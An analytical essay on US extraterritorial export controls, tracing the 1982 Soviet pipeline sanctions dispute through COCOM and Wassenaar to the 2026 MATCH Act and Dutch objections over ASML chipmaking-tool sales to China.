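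Allied governments backed their companies' pipeline contracts, and some ordered the companies to fulfil them. According to the chronology in *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), France ordered its companies on 22 July to deliver on schedule. Two days later, Italy announced that its companies would honour their contracts. On 3 August, Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act to order John Brown and three other firms to honour theirs. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had already said that his country would stick to its agreements. Even Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, complained that "we have been deeply wounded by a friend".

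Dresser France, a French company with a parent in Dallas, had agreed to supply 21 compressors made with the parent's technology. The parent told it to stop work. The French government then invoked a 1959 law that allowed it to requisition a company's services, and ordered Dresser France to deliver. The parent asked a US court to block any American penalties, but the judge refused. According to *Dresser Industries and the EAA*, Dresser France shipped three compressors on 26 August.

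The US penalties became milder as more companies disobeyed. Washington immediately cut off Dresser France and Creusot-Loire from all US goods, services and technology. Within a week, four senior officials, including the secretaries of state and the Treasury, advised Reagan to soften the penalties. When Nuovo Pignone and John Brown shipped their own equipment in September, they lost access only to US oil and gas equipment and technology. AEG-Kanis received the same penalty in October after shipping the first two of its 47 turbines.

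Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. In an August message to Congress, he had said that the sanctions were meant "to advance reconciliation in Poland" and that little had changed there (Reagan Library, 1982). His reason for ending them was a new understanding with the allies. In a radio address, he said the allies would sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, strengthen controls on strategic goods, and work towards common terms for export credit (Reagan Library, 1982). But France said it was not a party to the agreement, according to Ultimate70s' digest of that day's news, *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982). When a reporter suggested that he had caved in and that the Europeans "gave up pretty much nothing", Reagan denied it (transcript, Reagan Library, 1982).

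The embargo does not seem to have delayed the pipeline much either, though the administration had predicted a delay of up to two years. By September 1982 a Leningrad factory had assembled its first turbine of the size the embargo blocked, and Lind and Mastanduno cite a judgement that the Soviet Union was "virtually unaffected".

TSMC obeyed Washington in 2020, although John Brown and Creusot-Loire had not in 1982. The most important difference is probably that Taiwan's government did not order TSMC to keep supplying Huawei, whereas a French company that obeyed Washington would have defied a legal order from Paris. TSMC also had more to lose because it depended on US machines, while the European firms soon faced only a narrow ban on US oil and gas equipment. And Alsthom already knew how to make the rotors, so Washington could only forbid it to use the technology.

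Extraterritorial controls failed in the pipeline dispute because the allied governments thought the sales were in their own interest and were willing to protect the companies making them. The dispute doesn't prove that such controls always fail. COCOM also survived it. Its members went on to revise the lists, and in 1985 they agreed to review them continuously. The allied governments that had refused to treat a gas pipeline as a military threat were still willing to control goods they considered strategic.

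### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement does not fill the gap

COCOM closed in March 1994, after the Soviet collapse had removed its purpose. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and has 42 members. They share a control list, but each decides for itself what to export and to whom. No member can veto another's sale, and no formal rule stops a government from approving a sale that another member has refused, though it has to consult that member first.

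Wassenaar's founding document says the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states, so its members have never agreed to treat China as a target. Because of the unanimity rule that Kendler complained about, the other members cannot expel Russia without its consent, even though it invaded Ukraine, a fellow member (Wolf and Weinstein 2022).

Many US allies gave their export control agencies little power over goods not listed by the Wassenaar Arrangement or the three regimes for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology. Even an ally that wanted to match a new US control on China might therefore have had to change its law first.

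### The case for a successor

Bown, an economist, wrote three months after the United States imposed its October 2022 controls alone. He first argues that if American companies stop selling to China and foreign competitors don't, the competitors take the business, and US companies lose money without making anyone safer.

The Foreign Direct Product Rule is meant to prevent this by covering the competitors too, but Bown does not think this approach can last among democracies. He concedes that allied leaders may sometimes find it useful to blame Washington, because doing so can protect them from Chinese retaliation. But they eventually have to convince their voters that a control serves their own country's security. He wants the United States to share more intelligence to help them do so. Allies could also then tell US officials when those officials were seeing threats that did not exist.

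Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have the most detailed plan. In a May 2022 article, they proposed a successor to COCOM for a core group of technologically advanced democracies. They saw an opening in the response to the invasion of Ukraine, when the United States and 37 other countries adopted similar controls on Russia. Allies that had long said their laws did not allow such controls changed those laws.

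The members would begin by writing down what they had already agreed to do about Russia. They would then adopt a charter and choose an early joint control as a proof of concept, most likely on sales to military users in countries under arms embargoes. Each member would need a law that let it restrict exports to a particular country, and more enforcement staff. In return, trade among members would become easier, and most US extraterritorial controls would not apply to exports from member countries.

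This last incentive depends on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, because an exemption is worth having only if companies outside the regime remain subject to the rule. McGuire proposes a similar exemption for allies, but Wolf and Weinstein think unilateral controls are ineffective in the long run and want the exemption to help build a regime that can replace them.

Supporters of a new export control regime recognize that China is a harder case than Russia. Weinstein told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2022) that the approach used against Russia would have "vastly different results" in China, partly because so many supply chains run through it. She still recommended a new regime. Wolf (2023) made the same case to the Senate the following February in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*.

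### Why Lind and Mastanduno doubt both approaches

*Hard Then, Harder Now* accepts that effective controls almost always need other suppliers' cooperation, but advises against a new COCOM. It finds that one condition is as favourable as it was in COCOM's time, because the key technology is again concentrated in the United States and its closest allies, but that three others have worsened.

| | COCOM and the Soviet Union | Controls on China today |
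|---|---|---|
| Threat | The members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and repeated crises reminded them of the danger | Views differ widely: the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat, while South Korea and Taiwan fear provoking China |
| Trade | At most 10% of members' trade was with the Soviet bloc | China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
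| Institutions | Regular meetings, with decisions that applied to all members at once | Washington negotiates with governments one by one, and national rules differ |

Trade is probably the most important of the three, because it also gives China a way to punish countries that join. China supplies most of the world's graphite, gallium and germanium, and has already restricted exports of such minerals in response to US controls. The lack of an institution has also weakened the controls. Washington announced its controls before its partners did, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile foreign chipmaking machines.

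Lind and Mastanduno agree that a new COCOM could align national rules and improve enforcement, but they think asking countries to join would do more harm than good. Governments that depend on both Washington and Beijing would have to choose between them in public. Even in 1949, with much less trade at stake, European governments insisted on secrecy. If South Korea declined to join, the United States would have to threaten the companies of an ally it had hoped to recruit. Lind and Mastanduno also object to the range of purposes Wolf and Weinstein have in mind, which includes human rights and secure supply chains. COCOM's members agreed most easily when the list was short and plainly military.

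They are no more hopeful about imposing controls without allied agreement. They expect extraterritorial controls to cause the same anger as in 1982 and to encourage foreign companies to remove US technology from their products. Huawei's recovery is part of their evidence that a determined target adapts in the meantime.

They advise Washington to keep its list of controlled goods short and to resist using extraterritorial controls against allies. This is a plausible lesson from COCOM, which worked reasonably well in the 1960s with a narrow embargo. But it leaves open what Washington should do if an ally refuses to control something on the short list. They also doubt that the list will stay short. A former Biden administration official told them that he had fought "every day" to limit it, against pressure from the Defense Department, the armed forces and other agencies.

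## Where the views part: chipmaking tools made by allies

TSMC gave up Huawei as a customer because it needed American machines. The United States has less leverage over sales of the machines themselves, because two of the five companies that dominate the market, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, are based in allied countries. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*) and more than 40% of Tokyo Electron's in the year to March 2024.

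ASML and the United States depend on each other. ASML makes the light sources for its extreme-ultraviolet machines in San Diego and could not easily move that work. But no other company sells these machines, and Intel needs them as much as TSMC does. If Washington cut ASML off from American parts, it would also hurt chipmaking in the United States.

The US has less control over ASML's older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which contain less US technology. In 2020 ASML said it could ship them from the Netherlands to China without a US licence. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips with the best of these machines, called immersion machines because they print through a film of water.

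### A threat with an exemption

A third view, between the two already described, is that the rule works best as a threat that produces agreement. Washington writes a broad version of the rule and exempts any country that adopts similar controls. An ally that would rather not control a product at all may still prefer its own control to an American one, because its own officials then decide on the licences. The United States gets the local enforcement that BIS lacks.

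BIS tried this on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. It issued two new versions of the rule, one for Russia as a whole and one for Russian military users, and exempted the 27 EU members and five other countries that were planning similar controls. South Korea was not exempted. Its exporters faced having to ask Washington for permission to sell to Russia, so the government announced its own controls within days and sent its trade minister to Washington. South Korea won an exemption in early March.

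Most of the exempted countries wanted to punish Russia anyway, so their cooperation is little evidence that the threat worked. South Korea's quick change of course is better evidence, though South Korea was giving up far less trade with Russia than it would with China.

### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, after American lobbying. The US controls of October 2022 did not cover most other Dutch and Japanese tools. In January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished understanding. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September.

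The Netherlands and Japan both controlled the tools under existing law. The Dutch used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state cite public security to control goods that are not on the common EU list. Japan added the tools to its list under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Both measures applied to types of product, so they did not name China and left officials to turn down particular customers. Neither government had a ready equivalent of the Entity List or of the US ban on Americans helping China's advanced chip factories. This made it harder to match US limits on spare parts and servicing.

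In October 2023 BIS went further and claimed authority over two older ASML immersion models if they contained any controlled US content and were going to an advanced Chinese factory, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government began to require its own licences for the same two models, so ASML could apply to The Hague instead of Washington. This is probably the best example of the threat working, because the Dutch took over a control they had not originally wanted and ASML accepted it.

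In December 2024, BIS added two new versions of the rule. One covered advanced tools going to China from any country, and the other covered a much wider range of goods going to certain Chinese chip companies on the Entity List. A foreign tool could now meet the input test just by containing a chip made with US equipment, as nearly every modern machine does. BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

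The threat may have persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to do enough to earn their exemptions, or BIS may have granted them to avoid a fight with the two countries best placed to resist. Dutch and Japanese controls still fell short of the American ones, especially on servicing, and many members of Congress concluded that BIS had granted the exemptions without getting enough in return.

### The MATCH Act, step by step

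Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. It would turn the threat into a legal duty with a deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), the version as introduced, would require BIS and the State Department to do the following:

| Days after the bill becomes law | What US officials must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start asking allied supplier countries to adopt the controls |
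| 60 | List the tools and factories that the bill covers |
| 90 | Tell Congress which allies have not yet acted |
| 150 | Certify that every ally has matched the controls, or name those that have not and apply US controls to their exports |
| 240 | Do the same, if they have used the waiver |

The bill covers any tool that China and the other "countries of concern" cannot make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Whatever officials decide, the list of covered tools must include every immersion DUV machine and several kinds of etching and deposition equipment. Allies would have to refuse licences to export these tools anywhere in China. Existing foreign-owned factories there would be exempt, which protects Samsung and SK Hynix.

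The bill applies a stricter control to "covered facilities", which include Chinese factories that make advanced chips and any site that Huawei, SMIC or a Chinese toolmaker owns or has ever owned. Allies would have to block almost everything going to these sites. They would also have to block servicing, which the bill defines broadly enough to include remote software updates, training and troubleshooting. Machines like ASML's need constant maintenance, so a ban on servicing could affect chips that China is making now, while a ban on new sales would mostly affect future ones.

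The waiver lets officials extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. The defence and energy secretaries must agree, and the officials must certify that an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to adopt equivalent controls, rather than only promising to negotiate.

If an ally has not acted in time, the bill requires BIS to bring the ally's tools under US jurisdiction. One way is the direct-product test. The bill also covers foreign goods with any controlled US content, and goods containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with US technology. BIS could instead restrict the American components, for example by forbidding the San Diego plant to supply parts for machines going to China. Officials may lift the US controls once the ally adopts its own, but must restore them if the ally later weakens its controls. The act would expire after five years.

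Supporters point to the gap McGuire described, in which SMIC's most advanced factory keeps running on allied tools and maintenance. While that continues, US toolmakers lose business to foreign competitors and China still gets its machines. The bill's stated aim is to prevent such gaps and create "a level global playing field". Supporters argue that governments have had since 2022 to agree, and that a fixed date would stop Chinese factories from stockpiling tools during negotiations.

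### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government already accepts that some of ASML's machines should not go to China, but it objects to Washington making the decision. In November 2026 its foreign ministry told Politico that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

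Sjoerdsma also said that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all. That slightly overstates the effect, since ASML could still supply existing foreign-owned factories there. But China makes few lithography machines that compare with ASML's, so the bill's general test could cover most of what the company sells to Chinese customers. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

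ASML could survive losing sales to China. It had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it expects China's share of its 2026 sales to fall to about 20%. TSMC could also absorb the loss when it stopped supplying Huawei, but Taiwan's government did not try to protect those sales.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). He plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. He thinks existing agreements are enough to address American concerns, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026). The Dutch parliament has written to Congress, and on 4 December Jetten said his cabinet would too, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

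Other Europeans have backed the Dutch. Alongside Jetten, President Macron said that Europe must show solidarity when a member is under economic pressure. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that allies should consult and agree on export controls, according to *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. None of them has gone as far as the governments that ordered their companies to ignore Washington in the 1982 pipeline dispute. Sjoerdsma said only that his cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass.

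### Where the bill stands

As of 4 December 2026, the MATCH Act was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill with two other chip measures. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The leaders had not yet released the final text of the defence bill.

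The revised bill keeps the 150-day deadline but softens at least one part of the original. ASML and other toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas the original bill required officials to refuse it. This could matter a lot in practice, because licenses could keep some of those machines running.

Dagblad010 expected Congress to vote in mid-December and saw almost no chance of the measure failing as long as it stayed attached to the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The bigger risk for supporters is that someone removes the measure before the vote. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a different chip measure removed from that year's defence bill.

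### Would companies design out US technology?

Critics of extraterritorial controls often cite US export controls on satellites. In 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, and a single American part could bring a foreign satellite under those rules. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by selling satellites it advertised as free of restricted US parts, so China could launch them. By one common estimate, the US share of the satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

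The controls probably explain only part of that fall. The period starts four years before the law changed, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. Removing American parts was also difficult. Thales Alenia dropped its line in 2013, after US investigators found that an American supplier had sold it restricted components without the right licences. Still, Congress took the damage seriously enough to let the government loosen the satellite rules.

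ASML and Tokyo Electron have not publicly done anything similar, and it would be harder for them. Under the December 2024 rules and the MATCH Act, replacing American lasers or valves would not free a machine from US control if it still contained a chip made with US equipment. A toolmaker would need chips from factories without American tools, and China is the only country trying to build such factories.

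So the more serious risk is that Chinese toolmakers replace the allied ones. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to the Chinese state media report *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). In their letter to Congress, Dutch members of parliament similarly warned that Washington could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, as summarized in The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

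ASML has an interest in saying this, but it's plausible. A Chinese factory that cannot buy a Dutch machine has a strong reason to accept a bad Chinese one, and its orders pay for the next model. The counterargument is that Beijing was already subsidizing Chinese tools and would continue to do so even if ASML could sell freely. In that case, the controls bring some competition forward but deny China good machines in the meantime. If China is as far behind as ASML's chief executive has suggested, that tradeoff looks good for the United States. It looks worse for older kinds of tools, where Chinese companies are closer to catching up.

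### Does the rule go beyond national security?

International law gives states some room to regulate what foreigners do abroad if it threatens their security. The United States can cite that principle to justify controls on machines for making military AI chips. The objection is that several versions of the rule have no output test, so they also cover goods that pose no threat. The MATCH Act, as introduced, has the same problem because, read literally, it would stop a Dutch company from selling SMIC's factory a coffee machine with a chip in it.

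Defenders reply that the danger comes from the buyer. An ordinary pump is harmless in a brewery, but an advanced chip factory cannot run without pumps. They add that a list of sensitive goods would always miss something. They can also argue that companies accept conditions when they choose to use US technology, an argument the European Community rejected during the pipeline dispute.

The reply works for pumps, but not for coffee machines. Lithography machines are harder to judge because they clearly matter to security, but their connection to the United States is weak if the only American link is a chip inside. A narrower list of goods would answer part of the objection, though not the Dutch complaint about who decides.

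A court is unlikely to settle this soon. China complained to the World Trade Organization about the US chip controls in December 2022, but the US government says the organization should not judge its security measures. An allied government's response would matter more. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since the end of 2023, allows it to answer economic pressure on a member with tariffs and other trade restrictions. Macron may have been hinting at this law when he talked of solidarity.

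### Retaliation and bargaining

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. The rule also extended the footnote versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule to subsidiaries of the companies those versions cover. BIS wanted to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, and it acted without waiting for allies.

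China answered on 9 October with controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and many electronic parts. The controls copied the American approach by requiring foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of the goods' value, or if Chinese technology had helped to make them. Trump threatened new 100% tariffs. After he met Xi Jinping on 30 October, both governments suspended their new rules for a year. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025, and the rule was due to return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension.

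The episode shows that China can retaliate strongly enough to make Washington withdraw a US control. Such a dispute can also harm allies that did not start it. The Affiliates Rule brought Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner on the Entity List, under US export restrictions. The Dutch government took control of the company the next day, citing concerns about its management, and China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production for lack of basic chips.

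Supporters of tough controls can answer that China had restricted mineral exports before and would do so again, whether Washington acted alone or with others. Joint controls might even give China more targets for retaliation. But an ally that takes part in the decision can at least prepare for China's response.

Washington's bargaining with Beijing creates a different problem for the threat-and-exemption approach. If the Netherlands gives up sales to China to match an American control, and Washington then drops that control in a deal with Beijing, ASML has lost the business for nothing. The Dutch have reason to worry, because BIS quickly suspended the Affiliates Rule and relaxed its policy on Nvidia's H200 a few months later. The MATCH Act would partly fix this, because a president cannot suspend a law as easily as BIS can suspend its own rule. But it would also make it harder for Washington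 to back down if an ally defied its threat.
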